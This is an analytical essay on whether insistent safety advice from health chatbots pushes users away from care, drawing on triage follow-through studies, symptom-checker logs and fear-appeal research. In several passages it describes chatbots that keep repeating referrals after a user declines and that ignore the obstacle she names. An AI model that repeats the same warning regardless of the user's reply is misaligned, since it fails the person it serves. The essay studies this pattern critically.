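# When insistent safety advice from health chatbots drives users to disengage

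## How can correct safety advice leave a user worse off?

People consult health chatbots and symptom checkers about symptoms, medicines and their state of mind, often before they speak to a clinician and sometimes instead. When a problem might be serious, these programs commonly recommend a human service, such as a doctor, an emergency department or a crisis line. Some keep recommending it after the person has declined. Even medically correct advice can leave the person worse off, depending on what they do after reading it.

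In an invented case, a woman types to a chatbot that her chest has felt tight for an hour. The chatbot tells her to go to an emergency department now, because a tight chest can be a sign of a heart attack. She writes back that she can't afford it. The chatbot repeats the advice in slightly stronger words, and she closes the chat. Both replies are correct for the symptoms she described, because a typed description cannot rule out a heart attack and an emergency department can test for one. But the second reply gives her no new information and doesn't address the cost, the only reason she gave for staying at home. The company that runs the chatbot cannot see what she does next.

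The elements of this conversation are common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Most of those questions aren't about emergencies. *SymptomAI* (2026) cites research by Costa-Gomes and colleagues that found close to 20% of health-related AI chats involve assessing symptoms or discussing a condition.

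Cost is also a common reason people turn to chatbots for health advice. In an early 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 19% of people who had used AI for health said that being unable to afford a clinician was a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. When a chatbot tells these people to see a clinician, it is recommending the care whose cost led them to use the chatbot.

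### Triage by rule and triage by language model

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Triage advice is the level of care a service recommends, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance, while a diagnosis names the cause. The woman's tight chest might come from her heart, a strained muscle, acid reflux or panic, but the triage advice is the same until somebody has ruled out the heart. In *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven (2023) reviewed 28 publications and concluded that triage may matter more than diagnosis in these tools, since getting people to appropriate care can do more for their health than identifying the exact cause.

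Triage can err by recommending more urgent care than a case needs (over-triage) or less (under-triage), and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Pairon and colleagues describe symptom checkers as risk-averse, with designers favouring sensitivity (the share of true emergencies a tool catches) over specificity (the share of milder cases it correctly classes as non-emergencies). Some newer tools are less cautious and miss more emergencies as a result. In one audit the review covers, 22 symptom checkers under-triaged more than 40% of emergencies on average. Because a missed heart attack is much worse than a needless visit, a cautious default is easy to defend, at least for a single message.

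Neither error occurred in the chest-tightness case. The chatbot recommended the right level of care twice, so a more accurate triage model would have produced the same conversation.

The type of program matters more here. A rule-based symptom checker works through a set list of questions. Each answer selects the next question or changes a score, and at the end a table of rules converts the result into one of a few levels of care. The same answers always give the same advice, and a user with an objection the designers didn't foresee has nowhere to enter it. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, similarly contrast the rigid interaction patterns of older tools with the flexible conversation that newer ones allow.

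A chatbot built on a large language model has no such table. The model is a neural network trained first to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then to give helpful and safe answers. It generates each reply from the whole conversation, including the woman's message that she can't afford the visit. Its next reply could repeat the advice, drop it, suggest somewhere cheaper or ask her a question, depending on its training and any instructions the company has added. The reply can also vary from one run to the next. The two types of system overlap, because some symptom checkers also use machine learning and some companies add fixed safety rules to their chatbots.

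A symptom checker's advice can hardly be insistent, because it appears once per run and the user sees it again only by starting over. A chatbot can repeat the same advice in every reply for as long as the user keeps typing.

### Forceful advice and repeated advice

"Insistent" can mean two things, and the research on each comes from different sources. Warning intensity is how forceful a single message is in its wording, the danger it describes and the urgency it conveys. Persistence is how long an assistant keeps giving the same advice after the user has declined it. An assistant can warn forcefully once and then stop, or it can add the same mild sentence to 20 replies in a row.

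In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how long chatbots keep making referrals to a user who refuses them. Their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each referral, up to ten times. They defined a referral as any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, or to be near another person. A chatbot's score is the number of refusals after which it was still making referrals, so a chatbot that stopped after the first refusal scores zero. Chatbots that opened in nearly the same way diverged sharply after the first refusal, which is a good reason to measure the opening response and later persistence separately. The score does not measure how forceful the referrals were, so ten gentle reminders count the same as ten urgent warnings. Because the user was scripted, the scores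 also cannot show how a person would have reacted.

In the chest-tightness case, the second reply repeated the warning and made it stronger. If the woman left because of that reply, we cannot tell from her chat log whether the repetition or the stronger wording drove her away. Trials of health messages usually vary the wording of one message, while audits like the one by Nepal and colleagues count repetitions, so a result about wording may not apply to repetition. There is reason to expect different effects, because stronger wording may correct someone who has underestimated the danger, while repetition offers little to someone who has understood the danger and has named an obstacle.

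Advice to see a doctor can be useful at first, yet much the same advice can irritate the user days later, when she needs help with something else. Cao and colleagues followed 25 patients in China for four weeks, and the diary of one, a 21-year-old woman with a perforated eardrum, shows this change. Early in the study, two chatbots stressed that her ear problem was serious and recommended an examination. One mentioned a risk to the cranial nerves, and she decided at once to go to hospital. By Day 10 she was already under treatment and wanted advice for care at home, but she complained that the chatbot "kept telling me to see a doctor right away". The later advice did not answer her question, though it did not put her off medical care, as she saw clinicians 13 times during the study. One diary cannot establish a general effect.

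### Disengagement and the traces it leaves

Disengagement means turning away from advice. It takes five forms, most of which are hard or impossible for the service to detect.

| Form | In the chest-tightness case | Trace in the service's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the advice | She reads it and stays at home | None. Hospital or insurance records might show it, or somebody could ask her |
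| Restarting with other answers | She opens a new chat and calls the tightness "mild" | Two similar sessions, which the service can connect only if it can recognise her |
| Withholding information | Next time she asks about tiredness and leaves out her chest | None. The record is that of a milder case |
| Switching to another source | She asks another chatbot, a search engine or her sister | None at the first service |
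| Leaving | She closes the chat | The time of her last message, with no reason attached |

Leaving the chat is the easiest form of disengagement to count, but also the easiest to misread. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines about 11,000 real English-language health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs. In 55% of them, the user sent only one message. It is therefore normal for a chat to stop after the first piece of advice, and the user may have been satisfied, given up or left for hospital. Openly negative reactions appeared in only about 2% of conversations. After such a reaction, the conversation typically ended with one more reply from the chatbot, although users who disagreed with a reply were almost as likely to disagree again as to leave. Some of these logs are several years old, and people may behave differently with current models.

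Withholding information is probably the most dangerous form of disengagement, because it also makes the next piece of advice worse. If the woman learns that the words "chest" and "tight" prompt the assistant to mention the emergency department, she can avoid them, and the assistant will then give advice that suits the symptoms she describes but not her actual condition. Users also often leave out information without meaning to hide it. Paruchuri and colleagues describe users who ask for a diagnosis or treatment first and mention the relevant medical history only later. Chat logs include only the history that users eventually gave, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a warning teaches people to withhold information.

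Switching tools is the least worrying of the five. Three of the 25 patients in the study by Cao and colleagues used eight AI tools each. Another patient, who used three, wrote that she was sceptical of relying on a single model. The woman with the perforated eardrum had consulted two and acted when they agreed, so the second strengthened the advice of the first.

Asking people directly fills some of these gaps but introduces its own bias. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people whom chatbots had refused to help during mental health conversations, notes that users disproportionately share bad experiences online, while satisfactory ones often go unrecorded. Complaints about nagging chatbots are therefore good evidence that some users are annoyed, but they are a poor way to estimate how common the annoyance is.

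### Worse off than what?

Advice leaves a user worse off only in comparison with what the same person would have done, at the same moment, had the assistant spoken differently, so whether the user stayed in the conversation is the wrong test. For the woman with the tight chest, the alternative might have been a barrier question, which asks what stops her from getting the recommended help and whether any of it can be solved.

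Correct advice to seek care leaves a user worse off only if she stays at home after the assistant repeats it and would have gone for care after a different reply. If she closes the chat and drives to the hospital, leaving the chat did her no harm, and the repeated advice may even have helped. If she would have stayed at home whatever the assistant wrote, the repetition was useless but harmless.

The two tests can favor different assistants. In a hypothetical group of 100 people in her position, an assistant that repeats its advice might see 60 leave at once and 40 get care that night. With an assistant that talks about costs, 20 might leave and 35 get care, because some of the others settle into a long discussion of home remedies. The second assistant keeps far more users but sends fewer to a doctor. It could just as easily have sent more, so counting departures isn't enough to tell which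 assistant helps users more.

Insistent advice can also leave a user better off than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI tells of a woman in San Francisco who described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT. The family in Indonesia had put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous surge in blood pressure, and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure and sought admission to hospital. Without the warning, she would probably have tried to sleep it off. OpenAI selected this story from its own successes, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but anyone arguing for softer warnings has to account for people like her.

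The most important outcome is whether users follow the advice, but researchers often have to settle for a lesser measure. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and on interviews with 16 experts. It proposes that a responsible reply leaves the person more prepared to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. A conversation can reveal preparedness, but being prepared is only a step towards care, and people often do not follow urgent advice even when they have understood it.

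In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This figure does not show whether the AI had recommended a visit, or how many of these people would have gone anyway. The chatbots would have no record of the visits unless users came back and mentioned them.

We can't observe how the same person would have reacted to a different reply, so the usual way to test whether insistent advice drives people away from care is to randomly assign many people to one reply or the other and compare what care they get. No known study has done this with real chatbot users and different levels of persistence, so the claim is an inference from related evidence. The closest evidence comes from services that told people to seek urgent care and then checked whether they went.

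## Do people follow urgent advice, and what do they do instead?

Telephone triage lines had this problem long before chatbots did. A nurse or call handler asks about the symptoms and recommends a level of care, and the caller then decides whether to follow the advice. Where a health system records both the calls and the hospital visits, researchers can link the two and measure follow-through, meaning whether callers did what was recommended. Few studies of apps and websites have done this, so the evidence on digital tools consists mostly of what users said they intended to do.

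### After a telephone call

The largest studies concern NHS 111, England's telephone line for problems that are urgent but not emergencies. Call handlers without clinical training follow a computer algorithm, and clinicians help with some of the harder cases. A handler can dispatch an ambulance or advise the caller to go to an emergency department, contact a general practitioner (GP) or manage at home. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) linked London calls from October 2013 to September 2017 to the records of ambulance services, emergency departments, walk-in centres and out-of-hours GPs. The study sorted each patient's contacts into "flows", one for each health complaint, and counted a caller as having followed the advice if the first service used after the first call was the one the handler had recommended.

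By this measure, callers followed the advice in 69% of flows when the handler sent an ambulance, in 42% when the handler recommended an emergency department and in 83% when the advice was to manage at home. Handlers recommended an emergency department in 137,897 flows. The caller went first to an out-of-hours GP in 15% of these, and first to a walk-in, urgent care or minor injuries centre in another 7%. The linked records contain no further contact with any service in 34%.

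These percentages reflect how much effort the advice takes to follow, as well as callers' willingness to follow it. A caller who ignores the handler and stays at home counts as following advice to stay there, but as rejecting advice to go to hospital. An ambulance comes to the door, while getting to the emergency department takes transport, time and perhaps a babysitter. So some of the gap between 83% and 42% would exist even if callers found both kinds of advice equally convincing.

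The third of callers recorded as having "no further contact" may include some who got care, because the linked data left out daytime GP visits and private doctors. A caller who rang at noon and saw her own GP at three would be counted in this group. The omission matters most for advice to use primary care, which 35% were recorded as following, while 54% were recorded as contacting nobody. It may also help explain why callers seemed to follow advice less often during working hours (42%) than outside them (52%).

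Nakubulwa and colleagues report that 759,138 of the 3,579,786 flows they analysed, or 33.2%, had documented advice, but 759,138 is only 21.2% of the total. The rows of their results table sum to 1,188,195 flows with documented advice, which is 33.2%. The smaller number is from the subset they used for a regression analysis, which includes no one of unknown ethnicity. The error hardly changes the findings, since 43% of callers in the subset followed emergency department advice, against 42% in the larger group. A bigger concern is that the advice is missing for the other two-thirds of flows, and the researchers could not establish why.

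Callers to the same telephone service in the north of England appear much more likely to follow its advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) examined 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber over roughly the same years. Of the 241,174 callers whom handlers directed to an emergency department, 68.6% arrived at one within 48 hours, half of them in under an hour.

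Much of the gap between the regions may come from how compliance was defined. Lewis and colleagues counted any visit to a major emergency department within two days, even if the caller had tried somewhere else first. The London analysis treated callers as non-compliant if they stopped at an out-of-hours GP on the way to hospital. Also accepting visits to out-of-hours GPs and walk-in centres as adequate responses raises the London figure from 42% to about 65%. The London data also include children, so the two groups aren't fully comparable.

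An Australian study gives a clearer picture of what people do instead, because its records include insurance claims for ordinary doctors' visits. In *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017) followed 11,088 calls to healthdirect, a national nurse helpline. Nurses told 1,638 callers to go to an emergency department immediately, and 1,124 of them (68.6%) had an emergency or hospital record within 24 hours. Another 13 reached an emergency department on the second day, and 152 saw a doctor on the same or the next day. The other 349 (21%) had no recorded care in the first two days. Most saw a doctor later, though perhaps about something else, and only 33 had no linked record at all. The patients had volunteered for a long-term health study, so they may have been more careful about their health than most people.

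| Study | How the researchers judged emergency department advice | Ambulance | Emergency department | Doctor or primary care | Self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakubulwa and colleagues, London | First recorded service for the same complaint | 69% | 42% | 35% | 83% |
| Lewis and colleagues, Yorkshire and the Humber | Any visit to a major emergency department within 48 hours | 70% | 69% | Not measured | 82% stayed away from emergency departments |
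| Tran and colleagues, New South Wales | Emergency or hospital record within 24 hours | Not included | 69% | 65% | 78% |

Older research found similar rates. *Patient compliance with telephone triage recommendations* (Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher, 2012) combined 13 studies of nurse-run lines and found that patients followed the advice 62% of the time, least often when it was to see a GP. A Canadian study that Tran and colleagues cite, which also used linked records, found that patients followed advice to go to an emergency department 52% of the time. The true rate was probably higher, because the study failed to link 22% of its records.

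Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher list several reasons for not complying, one of which is that patients reported hearing different advice from what the nurse had recorded. These callers had not refused the advice and might have needed to hear it again, though a chatbot's user can scroll up and reread it.

People also report following advice more often than records show. Nakubulwa and colleagues mention an earlier postal survey in which over 80% of NHS 111 users said they had followed the advice, compared with about half in the London records. GP visits missing from the records explain some of that difference, and the kind of person who returns a survey may also explain some. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes self-reported rates as only slightly higher than those from providers' data. Whatever the size of the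 gap, self-reports are more likely to overstate how often people follow advice than to understate it.

Some of the 69% of callers who went to hospital as advised were going anyway. The Australian nurses asked callers what they had intended to do before they rang. Of those they sent to an emergency department, 32% had already planned to go there or call an ambulance, 15% had planned to look after themselves and 33% had not known what to do. Callers who had planned on emergency care had 2.6 times the odds of following the advice, compared with those who had planned to stay at home. The nurses sometimes asked this question late in the call, so the advice may have influenced the answers.

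### What users of digital tools intend to do

*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found very limited evidence on whether people follow online triage advice. In a later, overlapping review, Pairon and colleagues report that 57% to 67.5% of people follow it. They also report that people told to ring the emergency number or go to an emergency department were inclined to try primary care or self-care first, often because they thought the advice excessive.

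One of the studies behind that range, *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018), examined "Should I see a doctor?", a Dutch app that applies the national triage rules for out-of-hours primary care. Among 4,456 people with a current medical problem who answered a short questionnaire in the app, 65% intended to follow its advice. This was 75% for people told to contact their own GP, 67% for self-care, 61% for the out-of-hours clinic and 56% for waiting to see what happened. People were least willing to follow the least urgent advice, so resistance does not simply grow with urgency. But the app's strongest recommendation in the study was to contact a clinic, which is much less urgent than calling an ambulance.

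A triage nurse phoned 126 of the users. Thirty-nine said they did not intend to follow the app's advice, and they gave 33 reasons. The most common, about a third of the total, was that the app had not let them tell their complete story, a problem that repeating the advice would not fix. A little over a quarter of the reasons were that they had already contacted a doctor, and the same share were that they trusted their own judgement more. The group is small, and the reasons cover all kinds of advice, including advice to stay at home.

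NHS 111 in England allows a more direct comparison between a person and a program because people can use it by phone or through a website and app. Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,728 online users and 795 telephone users for *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*. Of the online users, 67.5% said they had followed all the advice, compared with 88% of callers. In the week after using NHS 111, 31% of online users contacted no health service, compared with 16% of callers.

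The second difference looks worse given what the two services had recommended. Fewer than 1% of completed online assessments ended with advice to manage the symptoms at home. Telephone handlers directed about 14% of callers to no other service, according to NHS figures for September 2018 quoted by Chambers and colleagues. So the callers who contacted nobody may largely be those who had no need to, while most of the online users who contacted nobody were probably going against the advice.

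But the survey is weak evidence that the technology is to blame. About one in eight telephone users returned the postal questionnaire, and Turner and colleagues estimate that even before the pandemic only 0.7% of online contacts led to a completed follow-up survey. The respondents also differed in age, with 30% of the telephone group 75 or older, compared with 7% of the online group. Older people with fresh memories of a conversation might follow advice more often for reasons unrelated to the medium.

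In the most recent comparison, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 completed encounters from January to August 2025 on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. Infermedica, which makes Symptomate, employs the authors. Visitors chose between a structured questionnaire and a chatbot that used a language model for the dialogue. The same statistical engine worked out the triage advice in both, so the main difference was how users gave and received information.

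Among users who answered a survey afterwards, 23.7% of the chatbot group intended to follow advice to go to an emergency room, compared with 10.5% of the questionnaire group. For advice to call an ambulance, the figures were 11.5% and 4.9%. More chatbot users also intended to follow self-care advice (85.4% compared with 61.9%), but the questionnaire group was slightly ahead for routine consultations. These figures alone don't show that a conversation doubles people's willingness to seek emergency care.

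Differences in who answered the survey could skew the comparison. Only 54% of people who started with the chatbot reached the triage advice, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Of those who finished, 31.2% of chatbot users and 5.9% of questionnaire users filled in the survey. Multiplying the two rates gives survey responses from about one in six people who started with the chatbot and about one in 23 who started with the questionnaire. People who complete a longer conversation and then answer more questions may be unusually cooperative or unusually worried. Marecka and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for these traits, and they warn against reading the difference as an effect of the interface.

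Whichever version they had chosen, users were far less willing to follow emergency advice than self-care advice, and this drop is harder to explain away. Their willingness to follow emergency advice was also low compared with the telephone studies, where 42% to 69% of people actually went to the emergency department. One likely reason is that people who ring a helpline are already seeking care, whereas anyone can open a free website out of curiosity or about a complaint they have had for months. The most common complaints on Symptomate were fatigue, abdominal pain and headache. Even so, most casual visitors who get urgent advice from a chatbot are likely to be unconvinced at first.

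### Starting again after emergency advice

Einstein Conecta, the app of a private hospital in São Paulo, normally requires users to log in, so it can record when people who dislike the advice go back to look for a different answer, which a survey cannot capture. Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025) examined the app's logs for 62,006 adults from May 2022 to December 2023 in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*.

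People open this part of the app to get an urgent video consultation. They first choose one of 17 complaints, such as headache or abdominal pain, and answer questions that screen for warning signs. Each symptom pathway ends with either a place in the queue for a video doctor or advice to go to an emergency department. Users can go back and change an answer, or start a new pathway with a different complaint. After emergency advice, 66% of users started another pathway in the same session, compared with 9% after the offer of a video consultation.

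These are percentages of pathways, although Accorsi and colleagues present them as percentages of users, grouped by the result of their first pathway. The 66% is 75,587 out of 114,525, and the 9% is 7,241 out of 80,451. The two denominators add up to 194,976, which is the number of all pathways in the study and more than three times the number of users. A user who kept trying is therefore counted repeatedly.

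Counting pathways instead of users can inflate the result substantially. Suppose one user gets emergency advice five times before she reaches the video queue, and another gets it once and closes the app. Only one of the two users tried again, but five of the six pathways that ended in emergency advice (83%) led to a new attempt. We therefore cannot tell from the 66% what share of people restarted after their first emergency advice.

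Subtracting the pathways that were followed by another in the same session still leaves a count of how sessions ended. By this count, 38,938 sessions ended on emergency advice and 73,210 on the offer of a video consultation. Although 59% of pathways led to emergency advice, only about 35% of sessions ended there. This assumes that the researchers matched each pathway to others in the same session, as they write. The published figures don't show how many of the sessions that ended on a video offer had begun with emergency advice.

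The same calculation suggests about 112,000 sessions, or nearly two per user. This changes how to read another of the study's findings, that 28% of users opened four or more pathways and one opened 63. Accorsi and colleagues describe these as counts for a single session, but the counts seem to cover everything a user did in 20 months. Some of these users opened several pathways simply because they fell ill more than once.

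New attempts were still about seven times as common after emergency advice as after an offer of a video consultation. Restarting was routine and easy in this app. About 90% of pathways lasted only one or two screens, and users spent around ten seconds on each. More than nine in ten users never went back to change an answer within a pathway, so when they wanted a different result they picked a different complaint. They weren't necessarily lying, since someone with both a headache and a fever can honestly start with either. But the second pathway might miss the symptom that triggered the warning in the first. The logs cover only what happened in the app, so nobody knows how many of these users went to an emergency department afterwards.

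### Why people don't go

None of these studies varied how insistent the advice was. Advice to go to an emergency department implies more danger than advice to see a GP next week, but following it can also mean a longer trip, a bigger bill or a lost night's sleep, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of these burdens. The linked call records do not show whether a nurse pressed a reluctant caller or mentioned the emergency department only once. Low follow-through after urgent advice is therefore not evidence that forceful advice puts people off, since several more ordinary explanations are also consistent with the data.

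Cost cannot fully explain why people don't follow urgent advice. Emergency treatment is free to residents of England, yet a third of the London callers whom NHS 111 directed to an emergency department had no recorded contact with any service. In Australia, which has universal health insurance, Tran and colleagues found no association between individual patients' socio-economic position and whether they followed advice, although people in better-off areas were somewhat more likely to see a doctor as advised. But the price of a visit should matter least in these countries. The Brazilian hospital usually requires private payment or certain insurance plans, and Infermedica did not record where its users lived. None of this research is a reason to doubt the woman with the tight chest when she says she can't afford to go.

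The evidence that distance is an obstacle is better. Australians in rural and remote areas had about a third lower odds of going to an emergency department when advised to than people in major cities, after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics. They were no less likely to follow self-care advice, as we would expect if travel were the obstacle. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the records left out some small rural hospitals and most care across state borders. Distance is also unlikely to explain the low figure in London.

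In the Brazilian app, the simplest explanation is that users wanted the video visit. They had opened the app to get one, the emergency advice blocked it, and entering another complaint might unblock it. Accorsi and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, but note that their logs don't record motives. On NHS 111 Online, by comparison, Turner and colleagues looked for signs that people were repeating the assessment until they got an answer they liked, and found that only 2.3% of contacts involved more than two assessments. That service mostly tells people where to go and doesn't offer a video visit, so users have less to gain from a different answer. The two services differ in many other ways, including how well they can recognise a returning user, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

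If the explanation is right, softer wording would have made little difference to the Brazilian users, because they were treating the triage questions as a barrier to the service they wanted. Any chatbot that makes its help conditional on users' answers gives them a similar reason to change those answers.

Finally, people who ignore urgent advice may often be right to. In Yorkshire, 16.5% of those who followed the advice and went to the emergency department did not need its facilities, and triage tools are designed to err on the side of caution. Some of the callers who stayed at home had presumably judged their condition correctly or started to feel better, but nobody examined them to confirm this.

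Other findings give reason to doubt that most refusals are wise. When the Dutch app told people to contact a doctor, the triage nurse agreed in 73 of 83 cases, although she was applying much the same rules as the app. In Australia, among callers whom nurses advised to go to an emergency department, those with very high psychological distress had less than half the odds of going compared with those with low distress. Yet the very distressed callers were more likely than the others to be calling about uncontrolled diabetes or an asthma attack.

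Patients also seek more urgent care than triage advises, and hospital records make it possible to check those decisions. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 289,748 callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours even though NHS 111 had recommended self-care or primary care. Hospitals admitted 37% of them, compared with 16% of the callers who went because NHS 111 had told them to. Some had probably got worse since the call. Others may have known something about their condition that the handler's questions had not brought out. A caller who turns down urgent advice may know something too, but if she stays at home, no doctor finds out whether she was right.

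## Does stronger wording make people act or turn away?

Researchers can separate the effect of a forceful warning from the effect of a long drive or a big bill by randomly giving similar people a milder or stronger version of the same message. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1950s, on topics such as smoking, condoms, dental hygiene and cancer. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message meant to frighten people into protecting themselves.

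A writer can make a message stronger by describing more danger, such as by changing "a tight chest is worth checking" to "this could be a heart attack". The writer can also apply more pressure, such as by changing "I'd recommend going to hospital" to "you must go to hospital". Researchers have mostly studied these two changes separately, and they have different theories about why each might put people off.

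### Fear and the feeling of being able to act

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages work on some people and fail on others. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, describe it as two judgements a reader makes one after the other.

The reader first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the harm seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message. If it seems serious and relevant, she becomes afraid, and the fear motivates her to do something.

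She then judges whether she can avoid the harm. Her judgment depends on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that she can carry it out. A reader who believes both focuses on the danger and usually follows the recommendation, which Witte calls danger control. A reader who doubts either one concludes that she can't control the danger, so she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the risk, avoid thinking about it or dismiss the message as an attempt to manipulate her.

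According to the model, describing more danger should therefore make people who feel able to act more likely to act, and people who feel helpless more likely to deny the problem. The woman with the tight chest may well believe that an emergency department can help her, but not that she can afford to go, so the chatbot's stronger second reply increases only her sense of threat. The model predicts that she will decide it's only a strained muscle, or close the chat to stop reading about heart attacks. When a message contains nothing about efficacy, the model also predicts that people will rely on past experience, so a previous hospital bill might make her feel less able to go.

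### Do frightening messages backfire?

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have tested parts of this model. Most report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If *d* is 0.3, about 62% of people who saw the more frightening message score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

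Witte and Allen reviewed more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) and found that stronger fear appeals were associated with better attitudes (a correlation of 0.14), stronger intentions (0.11) and more of the recommended behaviour (0.15, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.30). Stronger appeals were also associated with more defensive reactions, such as denial and avoidance (0.20). People who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice, so the same message seems to have led some people to act and others to resist. A company that heard only from the people who resisted could conclude that its warning had backfired, even if it had helped on balance.

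The evidence gave less support to the model's most distinctive prediction, that the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between the two. To their surprise, messages with a strong threat and weak efficacy persuaded people more than messages weak on both. They suggest that there were too few studies to detect an interaction. Yet they advise health campaigners that strong fear appeals work only alongside equally strong efficacy messages, and may otherwise backfire. Their results support adding efficacy information, but don't show that strong fear appeals work only with it.

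Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more sceptical. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, report that their meta-analysis found no clear effect of fear appeals on behaviour across eight comparisons (*d* = 0.11), but a positive effect across six comparisons when self-efficacy and response efficacy were both high (*d* = 0.31). However, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, cite the same meta-analysis as an example of negative effects.

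Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed a much larger collection of 127 articles, covering 27,372 people, and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the action works or that the reader can do it, but the data did not support the stronger claim that they backfire without one. They also found no support for an old theory that moderate fear persuades best because too much makes people shut down.

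| Meta-analysis | Size | Average effect of fear appeals | Effect without assurances about efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | *d* of about 0.30 on behaviour | More defensive reactions, but still some persuasion |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 8 comparisons | *d* = 0.11 on behaviour, not statistically significant | No clear benefit |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 127 articles, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Weaker, but no backfire |
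| Bigsby and Albarracín | 84 articles, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 on intentions and behaviour | *d* = 0.18 when the message did not state that the action works |

The meta-analyses in the last two rows are not independent, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one reused more than half of the earlier one's samples. The later one adds a separate estimate for each kind of efficacy. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included a statement that the recommended action works (0.35, compared with 0.18 without one). Statements that the reader was able to take that action made no detectable difference (0.29 with them and 0.31 without).

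Ability may still matter, because many of these statements simply reassured people that the action is easy, which doesn't help someone who can't afford an emergency visit. Only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. According to the figures Tannenbaum and colleagues give for it, warning people about their personal risk had the largest effect on their intention to exercise when the message contained no efficacy statement (1.42), and no positive effect when it contained only a statement about ability (−0.11). Each comparison had only 40 people, so I would not base a theory on that pattern.

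The best match for the woman's situation is a small group of messages that told readers the recommended action would be difficult. For these messages, Bigsby and Albarracín estimate an effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.23), which is consistent with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm. The estimate comes from only 575 people and is based on what the messages said, which may not match what readers believed about themselves.

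An experiment by Smalec and Klingle (2000) resembles a chatbot's referral because its messages about bulimia urged people to talk to somebody who could help. One version assured readers that this would be easy, while the other warned that it would be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. According to figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues, the threat increased the recommended behaviour with the first version (1.40) and reduced it with the second (−0.60). Each comparison included only 22 people, so the negative result could easily be chance, though the gap between the two versions is harder to dismiss.

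Individual experiments sometimes find that frightening messages backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. But the meta-analyses disagree mainly about people who feel unable to act, and even for them, the average results suggest that extra fear is more likely to be useless than harmful.

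These averages may not apply to chatbots, partly because many of the experiments measured only attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on both. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The more serious problem is that participants usually had to read the message. Allen and Witte point out that nobody knows whether ordinary television viewers watch a frightening advertisement to the end or change the channel. A chatbot user can leave halfway through a sentence. That is the reaction we want to know about, but most of these experiments didn't allow it.

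### Pressure and the freedom to choose

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Witte's model treats it as one of several ways of coping with fear. In the psychologist Jack Brehm's original theory, published in 1966, reactance doesn't require fear. People can resent an order to floss without being afraid of gum disease.

Researchers can't observe this urge directly, so they look for signs of it. Dillard and Shen (2005) had students read messages about flossing or heavy drinking, rate how angry and irritated they felt, and write down their thoughts. Coders then identified the thoughts that were critical of the message. Anger and critical thoughts were correlated closely enough to treat them as parts of one state, and Rains (2013) reached the same conclusion after combining 20 studies. Researchers separately ask whether the message seemed to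 pressure readers or make the decision for them, which is the supposed cause of reactance.

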